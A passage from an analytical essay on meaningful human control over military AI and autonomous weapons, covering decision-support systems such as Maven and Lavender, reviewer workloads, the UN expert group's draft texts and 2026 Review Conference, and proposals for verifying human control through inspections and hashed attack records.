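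After-action reviews are useful only if someone acts on them. Units can adjust their rules of engagement in response to reports because the military controls both. Dutch evaluations often don't lead to changes in the mandate, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while the evaluation is a national document. The evaluations also lack detail. They mention the rules of engagement and how often forces used their weapons, but parliament cannot tell from the number of shots whether the people who fired had time to think.

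The idea that control depends on far more than the operator also has support in NATO. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, a research group of the alliance's Science and Technology Organization treats meaningful human control as part of a complex system of people and technology. The group identified 17 possible methods to secure it, including design guidelines, measures of situation awareness and organisational training. Its "bowtie" model relates methods for individuals to those for systems, organisations and society. The group found no universal solution and hopes that others will develop the methods into practical solutions. AutoPractices, a toolkit for strengthening human agency, divides the life of a military AI system into nine stages, with tactical employment, where operators work, as the eighth.

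### Maven and the time for each decision

Armed forces were already using decision-support systems in war while these designs were still proposals. Ukraine uses several to combine data from battlefield sensors and produce recommendations. The best-known American one is the Maven Smart System, which combines data and uses computer vision and machine learning to help staff identify targets.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 publication by Probasco, report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with only 20 people and achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also state that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. This is the same as the ratio of 2,000 people to 20, so the factor may describe a saving in labour rather than in time, especially as the results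 were only comparable to those of the earlier cell.

Neither reading shows how well people considered each target. Most of the 2,000 probably spent their time collecting and passing on information, which software can do well. But some may also have noticed mistakes, as the image analysts did in Uruzgan, and the comparison does not show whether anything has replaced them.

In the US-Israeli war against Iran in 2026, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2026 report by Manson, consider such systems an important reason the US could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

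Faster information need not lead to hasty decisions. If software prepares a target file in ten minutes instead of ten hours, a command can use the time saved to examine the file more carefully or to attack more targets. The command makes that choice, and an operator who has to handle the resulting proposals can do little to change it.

A calculation with invented numbers, which do not come from Maven, shows how much this choice matters. A system proposes 1,000 targets a day to 20 reviewers, each of whom works one eight-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 8 × 60 = 9,600 minutes, or 9.6 minutes for each proposal. Small changes reduce this considerably:

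| Arrangement | Minutes per reviewer for each proposal |
|---|---|
| One reviewer per proposal, no breaks | 9.6 |
| One hour of each shift goes to breaks and handovers | 8.4 |
| Two reviewers examine every proposal, no breaks | 4.8 |
| Half the proposals arrive within four hours, reviewers spread evenly over the day | 3.2 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because targets do not appear at regular intervals. An inspector could accept a daily average of 9.6 minutes even though reviewers had only about three minutes for each of the 500 proposals that arrived within those four hours.

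Whether 9.6 minutes is enough depends on the work. Confirming that a known radar truck has not moved might take two minutes, while establishing who is inside a house could take all day. If a proper review takes 30 minutes on average, the command needs 63 reviewers for 1,000 proposals a day. With only 20, it should accept no more than 320. Commanders can easily write such a limit into an order, and it protects reviewers better than an instruction to be careful.

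The command could also divide the time unevenly. If 900 clear cases take five minutes each, the reviewers have 51 minutes for each of the other 100. But someone must first decide which cases are clear. If the software sorts the cases, it determines where people look, as in TDP10, and a hospital it fails to detect will get only a five-minute review.

### Lavender and the confidence that commanders accept

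Israel's use of the decision-support systems Gospel and Lavender in Gaza has caused the most controversy. The Israeli military used them to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. According to the first reports, the people who reviewed the possible targets Lavender produced had only seconds to decide on a strike.

Kahn and colleagues think this account was probably wrong. They cite a 2024 report by Dwoskin, according to which the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted in Israel's rules of engagement. They discuss the matter only briefly and give no other figure for how long a review took, so the length of reviews remains in dispute.

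Both accounts can be partly true because they concern different decisions. The first concerns the reviewer's decision about a single name, while the second concerns the commanders' decision about the confidence level the system must reach before it puts a name forward. Even if reviewers had plenty of time, the commanders' decision would determine much of what happened.

Suppose a system gives each person a score from 0 to 100, and the scores are accurate, so nine out of ten people who score 90 are combatants. If the command accepts scores of 90 and above, one in ten of those at the threshold will be a civilian. Lowering the threshold to 80 adds names and raises that share to one in five. A reviewer who sees only the data behind the score will struggle to tell which people are civilians, whether the review takes 20 seconds or an hour. As in the experiments on wrong advice, reviewers need evidence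 that does not come from the machine.

Setting the threshold is therefore a moral decision, and a form of prior control over everyone in the database. The Dutch framework would place it in the rules of engagement, before use. A command that takes this decision seriously would record who set the threshold and how many civilians they expected to be among the names. After the first strikes, staff could compare that number with what they learned about the dead. A threshold that commanders chose under pressure in the first week of a war should not stay in force for months just because nobody was responsible for reviewing it.

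The reviewer's orders also determine whether they must find reasons to approve a name or reasons to reject it, and whether anyone objects when they reject one. If approval requires no reasons, a tired reviewer will tend to approve. Reviewers who have to justify each rejection to a superior, but not each approval, soon learn that approving is easier. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point when they attribute much of the concern about these systems to human error, except where an organisation's procedures require operators to follow recommendations without critical thought.

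### When a crew overrides a correct reading

Commands need to do more than train people to distrust the software, though that would be a natural response to Gaza. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the combat system's correct reading.

A human was firmly in control of that decision, at least in the sense that a human made it without interference from the machine. But the crew lacked an accurate understanding of the situation, although the information was available on the ship. Their error resembles the problem of many hands on a small scale, because information in one part of the organisation did not reach the people making the decision in another.

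Being sceptical of software is also a different skill from judging when it is right. In the West Point study, cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but apparently no more willing to accept good advice. A course that warns officers about faulty software could therefore prevent some wrongful strikes and cause others. Training should mix cases where the machine is right and the crew's first impression is wrong with cases where the reverse is true, so that participants cannot learn a simple rule.

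Commands can prepare for such disagreements by testing the system with the actual crew to see how often each is right when they differ. If the system is usually right about civilian aircraft, the command could order the crew to hold fire after a "civilian" reading until a second officer has looked at separate evidence. A "hostile" reading would not have the same force, because wrongly holding fire and wrongly firing have different consequences. If a missile is seconds away from the ship, the delay could be fatal, so the order would need an exception, and the crew would have to practise recognising when it applies.

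Reviews tend to find mistaken strikes but miss correct warnings that people rejected. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. A strike on the wrong target leaves a crater and bereaved families, and may lead to an inquiry. If a reviewer rejects a correct warning and nothing happens that day, nobody asks about it. To learn from both kinds of error, a command has to record the recommendations its people rejected and their reasons, and examine a sample as carefully as it examines strikes.

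## Is there an agreed standard against which control could be checked?

A command that caps the number of proposals its reviewers handle, or sets an expiry time for every approval, decides for itself how much control is enough. To check that decision, an outsider would need a standard the command did not write. Nearly every government in the debate accepts that humans must keep some role in the use of force, but governments disagree about what to call this role, how large it must be, and whether a weapon without it should be illegal.

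### What the US, the UK and NATO ask for

The 2023 US Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy does use the word "control", but explains it as the need to understand the appropriate form of human involvement for each application or context. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for appropriate levels of judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility.

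The word "appropriate" is useful because a naval gun that shoots down missiles needs different supervision from a drone over a village. But none of these sentences gives a way to tell an appropriate level from an inappropriate one. If reviewers had three minutes for each proposed target at busy times, their ministry could call that appropriate and a critic could call it reckless without either misusing the word.

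The policies also differ in scope. The American sentence concerns the design of weapons, so it does not cover software that only proposes targets to a person. The British sentence would cover such software, because it concerns AI systems for defence in general.

### Judgment or control?

The US prefers "judgment" to "control" on principle. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) quotes a US submission to the UN, in which the US argued that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify the genuine challenges". The US also holds that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context and that a computer may perform some functions better than a person.

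This view has some merit. Someone who approves every target by reflex controls whether the weapon fires but exercises no judgment. A guided torpedo steers itself, but it probably carries out the decision to sink a particular ship more faithfully than an unguided one would.

Judgment is of little use to a person who cannot act on it. The user of a Harpy may correctly judge after launch that the attack has become wrong, but the attack will go ahead anyway. A standard therefore needs to cover both the quality of a person's decision (judgment) and whether that decision has any effect (control).

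### What the UN draft requires

States have tried to combine the two words in the CCW talks. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft that left open whether the result would be a treaty.

In early drafts, a lack of control was itself a ground for prohibition. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that prohibited the use of systems operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". Article 36 (2025) welcomed the combination of a duty to ensure control and a ban on using systems without it. By December 2025, the draft no longer contained the ban. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected that the draft no longer made clear that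 a lack of control warranted a prohibition.

If either version became law, the wording would affect what an investigator had to prove. A commander might, for example, send out an autonomous weapon without ever learning how it selects targets. Under the 2024 wording, the investigator could ask whether the weapon operated without human control and, if it did, call its use illegal. Under the later wording, the investigator would have to prove something else, such as that nobody could anticipate and limit the weapon's effects.

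The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), does contain a list of measures by which states "should" ensure human judgment and control:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects.
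- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or neutralise itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

An inspector could check control against this list more easily than against the word "appropriate", though the list gives no figure for any of the limits. It also seems to allow prior control, since a weapon that nobody can contact after launch would satisfy the fourth measure if it destroyed itself when its time ran out. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations in 2025 whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target.

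Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the group reached agreement in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries accepted a text. At the start of that last session, paragraph 36 of the draft had a similar list. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to keep the list and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

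The group settled on "control and human judgment" instead. The phrase could be read as allowing control by something other than a human. Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the paragraph makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate complains that paragraphs were deleted and that a few delegations introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

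States that accepted the same words also understood them differently. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide its forms and methods, in which case a state could hardly fail the standard.

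The definition of an autonomous weapon matters too, because none of these measures apply to a weapon outside it. Before the group adopted the definition, in den Bosch recorded how it should be read. A weapon counts if it can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its designers intended. It still counts if it is given a class of targets to search for, so a Harpy looking for one type of radar would be covered, though a weapon sent against a particular formation that an officer has picked out might not be. Decision-support systems such as Maven and Lavender are outside the definition as long as a person orders the attack, although much of the wartime controversy concerns them.

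The draft treats control as a means of complying with international law, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) warned that this focus could downplay the broader importance of meaningful human control. If lawful attacks were the only aim, a machine that reliably attacked lawfully would need very little human control. That would not satisfy anyone who values control for the sake of human dignity.

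### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts' report went to a Review Conference in Geneva, which had to decide what to do next. Support for a treaty was broad. By early September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 76 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, 70 of them parties to the convention. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states in favour of a binding instrument at 98 halfway through the conference.

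Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Russia and the US resisted, and because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, a single objection can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to binding rules.

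*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the last night. The account is detailed but partisan, since Løvold belongs to Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain. Later versions proposed an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone.

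*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The ministry has a point, because the parties now have a mandate to draft an instrument and not only to discuss one. But the conference left open the main questions about a standard for checking control: whether the instrument will bind anyone, whether it will prohibit anything, and how much human control it will require. Even the term is unsettled, since the ICRC still used "meaningful human control" in its appeal to the conference.

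### Do experts agree any better?

Experts might find it easier to agree than diplomats, who have national interests to protect. In 2024, three researchers at TNO and in Australia, two of whom had helped devise the control patterns P1 to P5, looked into this by interviewing twelve experts for two hours each: four in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

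The experts discussed eight systems: a car, the Reaper drone, an anti-radar weapon like the Harpy, the face-recognising drone from *Slaughterbots*, a robot that follows written prompts, a humanoid robot teammate, a computer virus modelled on Stuxnet (which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges) and a program that spreads propaganda on social media.

The researchers used the repertory grid, a method that brings out the distinctions people make without suggesting any to them. The interviewer presents three systems and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. An expert might answer that people control the car and the Reaper continuously, but the face-recognising drone only beforehand. That distinction is a construct, with "continuous" at one end and "prior" at the other. The expert then rates all eight systems on it from 1 to 5.

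The twelve experts produced 156 constructs. Many expressed the same idea in different words, so the researchers sorted 111 of them into 17 shared categories. The most common were autonomy, destructiveness, timing of control and physical embodiment. Another 26 constructs came from one expert each, and the researchers set the other 19 aside as unclear.

To measure agreement, they calculated the overlap between every pair of experts, dividing the number of categories that both used by the number that at least one of them used. Here is a small invented example:

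- A philosopher uses autonomy, timing of control and trust.
- An engineer uses autonomy, destructiveness and training.
- An officer uses timing of control, trust and training.

The philosopher and the engineer share one category out of five, an overlap of 0.2, as do the engineer and the officer. The philosopher and the officer share two out of four, an overlap of 0.5. The average overlap is 0.3, although no category appears on all three lists.

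No category was common to all the real experts either. The average overlap between pairs of experts was 0.1755, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. Two experts who each used ten categories would have about this overlap if they shared three, since they would have used 17 different categories between them and 3/17 is 0.176.

This low figure reflects what came to mind during an interview more than what the experts believe, since an expert who never mentioned trust may still consider it essential. It also depends on how the researchers grouped the constructs, and they knew of no other repertory-grid study that used the same measure and could serve as a comparison. The interviewers asked how control differed between systems, not what an adequate standard would contain.

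Interviews with twelve people are enough to show that specialists can misunderstand each other and to collect a vocabulary that a larger survey could test, but not to show how common any view is or whether engineers as a group differ from philosophers. The one participant from the armed forces cannot represent them, and all twelve people came from Australia or the Netherlands, so the sample provides no evidence about views in Russia, China or the US.

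Overall, the experts gave the anti-radar weapon and the face-recognising drone similar ratings, though they described the two in different terms. Some saw no fundamental difference between them, while others considered the drone highly immoral because its face recognition would be unreliable. Several said they needed to know more about testing and conditions of use before they could judge. A standard that required armed forces to disclose such facts might therefore settle some disagreements that look like differences of principle.

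### Five elements, or a better adjective?

The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik looked for common ground in what others had already written. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arranges it into five connected elements. An officer who plans to send a Harpy against enemy radars could go through them like this:

1. Awareness: the officer knows how the weapon detects radars, where it tends to fail, and what else is in the area.
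2. Weaponeering: with this knowledge, the officer decides whether the Harpy suits the attack and how to configure it.
3. Context control: the officer limits the search to two hours over an empty stretch of desert.
4. Prediction: the officer can now foresee reasonably well what the weapon will hit.
5. Accountability: because the officer could foresee the result, others can fairly hold the officer to account for it.

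The order matters because the other elements depend on awareness. Without it, the officer may choose the wrong weapon and set the wrong limits, and any prediction is a guess. Accountability also suffers, because the officer could not foresee the result. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails: ignorance of the system, automation bias, and a poor grasp of the situation around it.

These elements are specific enough to turn into questions, such as what training the officer had or who chose the search area, but they do not include thresholds. For example, Kwik's framework lists what to ask about prediction, but not how accurate a prediction must be.

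In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Holland Michel (2026) considers the word "meaningful" beyond repair. Some people take it to require a hand on the trigger, while others think an engineer who writes the targeting code exercises part of the control. Years of argument have left the word with even less meaning. Holland Michel also finds it too passive, because a user can have a kill switch, a chain of command and every other instrument of control without being obliged to use them.

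The essay proposes "mindful" human control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when fatigue, stress or bias is affecting their judgment. An interface could help by making the user check another source for signs of civilians before approving an attack. After an incident, investigators could ask whether the user had been as attentive as one could reasonably expect.

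The complaint about passivity is justified as a criticism of lists of conditions. In the firefighting experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, participants could take over any decision, but they seldom took over the sensitive ones that the AI had assigned to itself.

However, "mindful" is no easier to check than "meaningful". A log can record that a reviewer spent nine minutes on a target and opened a second source, but not what the reviewer was thinking. People can also pay close attention in support of a mistaken belief, as the Predator crew did in Uruzgan. Holland Michel would reply that a mindful crew would have noticed its own bias. That is probably true, but people are bad at recognizing their own biases.

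The proposal also fits real-time control much better than prior control. Once a Harpy is in the air, nobody's attention can change what it does, so mindfulness could apply only to the planning. Holland Michel concedes it may be too late to replace the term "meaningful human control" and suggests using mindfulness as a standard for judging such control. This would add to Kwik's elements a check on whether people actually used the control they had.

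### A flexible term or specific requirements?

Applying different standards to the same case shows how much their wording matters. Suppose an officer launches a Harpy-like weapon for two hours over an empty desert, with no radio link. The Lieber Institute's article lists elements of control that states named to the UN in 2024, including sufficient information, limits on targets and area, and the ability to change or interrupt the weapon's mission. The table compares that list with the other standards.

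| Standard | Would the launch pass? |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Probably, if judgment before launch counts as appropriate |
| Elements that states named in 2024 | No, because nobody can interrupt the weapon or change its mission |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Probably, if the weapon destroys itself when its time runs out |
| Kwik's five elements | Probably, if the officer can predict which radars it will find |
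| Holland Michel's mindful control | Unclear, because nobody can act on what they notice after launch |

A rigid rule can lead to the wrong result. If every weapon had to accept a command to stop, armed forces would have to give up the Harpy even in places where it endangers hardly anyone. They might also depend on communication links that fail. The Lieber Institute's article mentions the Uran-9, a Russian combat robot whose remote control often malfunctioned in Syria. The article concludes that meaningful human control works better as a framework for reviewing weapons and setting rules in advance than as a test on the battlefield.

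Flexible wording also made the agreement of September 2026 possible, since Austria and Russia would never have accepted the same number of minutes or square kilometres. But it lets the armed force using the weapon decide whether its own control was sufficient. If a strike goes wrong, that force can describe whatever control it had as appropriate to the context, and nobody can prove otherwise.

The two approaches can be combined. A treaty or a national law could leave the amount of control open but require the armed force to specify it before using the weapon. For the desert launch, the force could do this in a document like Devitt's advance control directive, which would also state what would make the plan unacceptable. It could set quite different terms for a house search with robots.

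Some minimum would still be necessary, or a force could set itself a careless standard. The 2024 list, the December 2025 draft and Kwik's elements have enough in common to suggest one: people who understand the weapon, limits on its targets, time and area, and somebody who answers for the result. The three do not all include the power to intervene after launch, and supporters of prior control and those who want a human decision in each attack are least likely to compromise on this point. A force that had to state its terms in advance would at least have to choose between these two positions for each weapon before a strike.

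## Can anyone verify that a human was meaningfully in control?

An armed force that has stated how much control it will keep over a weapon could still break its word and deny it afterwards. Verification means that someone other than the weapon's user checks. The checker would have to answer three separate questions:

- Can the weapon attack without a human?
- Did a human order this particular attack?
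- Was that human's control meaningful?

Verification involves three separate questions: what the machine can do, whether a person ordered the attack, and how good that person's control was. A drone that can select its own targets may spend a whole war under remote control, and an operator whose command is required before a drone can fire may approve whatever the software proposes. Most proposals for verification address the first two questions, because inspectors can examine hardware and recorders can store commands, but judging the quality of a person's control takes other evidence.

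### Why it is hard to tell what a weapon can do

Arms inspectors have usually relied on things they can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron radiation. Nobody has a comparable instrument for autonomy. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz think the methods for doing this do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

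Verification is difficult because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that inspectors could in principle read the software, but armed forces would find this much too intrusive. Even if they agreed to it, they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that some weapons may already find, track and rank targets by themselves and need a human only to approve the attack. Removing that step could be as simple as changing a setting.

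A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. Altmann thinks such a ban is no longer achievable, since around 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021), the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission reasoned that foreign inspectors would need access to a weapon's code at short notice, and that states would refuse because access would endanger the security of their weapons. It gave this as one reason to oppose a global ban.

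Altmann warns that in earlier debates, some people complained about verification because they did not want to argue openly against arms control. That charge does not fit the commission, which argued openly that a ban would harm US interests. It also recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy develop technical means of verification, so it did not think the problem was insoluble.

Some of the work of developing an autonomous weapon may be visible. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons will need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. Their argument is plausible for swarms that attack warships or air defences, but less so for simple weapons. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

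### Inspecting only part of the machine

Inspectors may not have to read all of a weapon's software. In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mittelsteadt (2021) describes a drone as a set of subsystems, such as navigation, communications and weapon release. The inspected state would open the subsystems involved in using force as a "verification zone". It could keep the others, including the operating system, closed as "quarantine zones", and inspectors would assume that AI runs in all of them.

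The inspectors then trace where a command to fire can come from. If it can come from a closed subsystem, they cannot rule out that AI gives it, but they can rule this out if the command can come only from an open subsystem that leads back to a human's controls. A small program called a checkpoint would sit between the zones and block all other commands. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to read and understand.

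The value of such an inspection depends on what the checkpoint lets through. Mittelsteadt describes one that accepts target coordinates from a closed navigation AI but blocks its command to fire. A drone with this checkpoint cannot attack by itself, but its AI may still choose every target, with the human only giving the command to fire.

Current weapons are not built for this kind of inspection. Mittelsteadt expects that armed forces would have to introduce the zones gradually, as they develop new systems. The checkpoint might slow a weapon down, and opening its subsystems to inspectors could help hackers.

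Looking for AI chips would be less intrusive, and Mittelsteadt suggests it as a first step. A large autonomous drone probably needs such chips to react fast enough, but an ordinary processor can also run AI, though more slowly, and that may be enough for a small drone. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) list restricting the supply of computing hardware as a possible route to verification, alongside intrusive inspections and limits on features that outsiders can observe, such as a system's size or payload. Restricting hardware has a similar weakness because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes, small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

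Even a perfect inspection is valid only until someone changes the software. Mittelsteadt suggests detecting changes with a hash code, a short code that a computer calculates from any data, such as a text or a program. One common method turns the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing a single letter produces a completely different code, and nobody can rebuild the text from the code. Inspectors could therefore keep the hash code of a drone's software without learning any secrets, and compare it with one calculated at their next visit.

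Inspectors can tell from a different code that the software has changed, but not how. If an armed force improved its drones' software every month, the codes would never match, and inspectors would have to examine the weapon again each time.

Another of Mittelsteadt's ideas is closer to the neutron detector. Electronic devices give off faint radiation as they run, so a sensor on the drone could learn the normal pattern and report anything unfamiliar. In one research project, a similar method detected malware more than 99 percent of the time. The sensor for weapons is still theoretical, though. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming can alter the radiation, so false alarms could be common on a battlefield, where jamming is routine.

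### Recording each attack

Gubrud and Altmann avoid most of these problems by giving up on advance checks. Under their proposed treaty, a human would have to select each target and order each attack, and armed forces would keep records to prove it. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with a few additions. It can be followed through an invented attack, in which a remotely controlled drone fires a missile at a radar truck:

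1. Before the war, the state registers the drone with the organisation that implements the treaty. Inspectors check two "glass boxes", one on the drone and one on the operator's console. The name refers to their hardware and software, which are open for everyone to examine.
2. The operator and the responsible commander each use a physical key that carries an identity code. The weapon does not work without the keys.
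3. The operator selects the truck and, at 14:02:31, orders the launch. The console saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands and the two identity codes. This record goes into a black box that stays with the state.
4. The glass box on the console calculates a hash code from the record and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier".
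5. At 14:02:32 the drone launches the missile. Its own glass box detects the launch and stores the time, with a hash code of the drone's data.
6. The console sends its identifier to the drone over the radio link, and the drone's glass box stores that too.
7. At their next visit, inspectors download the hash codes and times from both boxes. The codes are gibberish to anyone who steals them.
8. Eight months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for the original records. The state hands them over, and the inspectors calculate the hash codes again.

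If the codes match, nobody has altered the records since the attack. The command must also come before the launch. If the drone had fired at 14:02:30, the command at 14:02:31 could not have caused the launch. With only a second between command and launch, the two clocks would have to agree to within a small fraction of a second. The console's identifier in the drone's box shows that the console and the drone were in contact at about the time of the attack.

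Inspectors could examine a random sample of attacks instead of every one. Suppose an armed force carries out 2,000 drone attacks in a year, 20 of them without a human order. If inspectors choose 100 attacks at random, they have about a 64 percent chance of picking at least one of the 20. With 300 attacks, the chance rises to about 96 percent. These figures hold only if the inspectors' list includes every attack and the record of an unordered attack shows that no human ordered it. An attack by an unregistered drone would not be on the list, so inspectors could find out about it only from other evidence, such as witnesses.

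A matching hash code does not show that the record was accurate when the console made it. Gubrud and Altmann also concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, because a key identifies its owner, who may not be the person who used it. Altmann says researchers still have to study possible cheating systematically and test the boxes, starting with simulations.

The costs seem modest, because armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks. Altmann considers the main obstacle political. Nobody knows whether states would hand over the records when asked. A refusal would at least be easy to notice, because the stored code would prove that a record had existed.

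### Which control patterns the scheme fits

The scheme fits P1 best, where one operator controls one weapon over a live link. With the other patterns, more of what matters happens away from the console:

| Pattern | What the records could show | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| P1: real-time | What the operator saw and ordered | What else was taking up the operator's attention |
| P2: distributed real-time | What reached the person who gave the order | What other team members knew but did not pass on |
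| P3: prior | Who launched the weapon, and with what instructions | The scene at the moment of the attack |
| P4: goal-based | Who set the goal | How the machine got from the goal to a target |
| P5: human-machine teaming | How people answered the machine's questions | What the machine should have reported but did not |

The remedy for P2 is fairly simple. The team could record every workstation and the conversations between the people using them. Holder used transcripts of this kind to trace how "children" became "adolescents" before the strike in Uruzgan.

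P3 is a bigger problem. Altmann proposes a variant for weapons that destroy themselves in the attack. Just before destroying itself, the weapon sends its data to the control station, which calculates and stores both hash codes. This would suit a small drone that an operator steers into its target, but it would not work for a Harpy, which attacks without contact with its user and destroys any records on board.

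Gubrud and Altmann might not see this as a flaw, since their treaty would ban most weapons that select their own targets. It would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, provided a human supervises them. The scheme therefore tests for real-time control. Devitt and Wood believe that control exercised in advance can also be meaningful, and verifying that would require a different kind of record.

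Before launch, the user could write down the search area, the time limit, the type of target and what they knew about the area, then deposit a hash code of this record with an outside body. If the weapon later hit a radar beside a hospital, investigators could check whether the site was inside the search area and whether the record mentioned the hospital. The hash code would prove that the record was written before the strike.

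It still would not show that the user had foreseen this attack, so an investigator would have to judge whether the user had prepared well enough.

### What console records show about the operator

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation to the UN talks describing an operator who reflexively approves whatever strikes the weapon recommends. This operator would pass the record-and-hash scheme, because the right keys are in place, the operator's hands are on the controls, and the command comes before the launch.

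Altmann nevertheless concludes that the scheme can check "with an adequate degree of certainty" whether attacks were under meaningful control. That seems fair if meaningful control means only that a human gave the order, but it is too strong if the human must also have had the time, information and understanding to decide well.

Records are better at ruling out meaningful control than at confirming it. If a truck appeared on the screen two seconds before the launch, the operator cannot have considered the attack carefully. Two minutes would have allowed careful thought, but the operator may have been looking at something else.

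The screen recording could also show what evidence the operator had. Under Gubrud and Altmann's demanding standard, the commander must be able to distinguish combatants from civilians and weigh the expected harm "without relying on machine assessment". The commander must hold fire if the information is insufficient, and the operator must refuse to use a system that does not give them firm control over selecting and attacking targets. If the recording showed only a red symbol marked "hostile", an inspector could conclude that the attack failed this standard. Many attacks that depend on decision-support systems would also fail it.

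Freedom to refuse is harder to check because the scheme records only attacks. Suppose two operators each launch 50 attacks in a month. One received 50 proposals and approved them all, while the other received 200 and rejected 150. Their records would look much the same. Inspectors would need to see the rejected proposals to tell the two apart, and would also need to know what happened to people who rejected many. Even a high rejection rate might only mean that the software was poor.

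Some failures begin long before an operator uses the system. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab, killing 168 people, including over 110 children, according to the Iranian authorities. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, cite a Military Times investigation into the strike. The likely cause was that the Maven Smart System had used old data, which still classified the site as a military compound although it had been a school for over a decade.

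A perfect recording of the launch might show only that a human had ordered an attack on a site listed in the target file as a military compound. Investigators would also need the file, the date of each piece of information in it, and the names of those who should have checked it. An armed force could add all this to the sealed record with little effort. Inspectors would then know how old the information was, but not whether the person who approved the target had noticed its age.

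To verify that a human was meaningfully in control, outsiders would need training records, interviews and tests in which someone plants errors in the machine's output. The scores for control that researchers have tried in experiments might also help, but they are still crude, and the armed force would have to let outsiders use them on its operators.

Inspectors would also need to know what counts as meaningful human control, and states have not agreed on that. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye stated for the record that one paragraph of the experts' text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters a human has authorised beforehand. An inspector who accepted this reading could judge an attack compliant when Gubrud and Altmann would call it a violation.

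### Evidence from speed, numbers and wreckage

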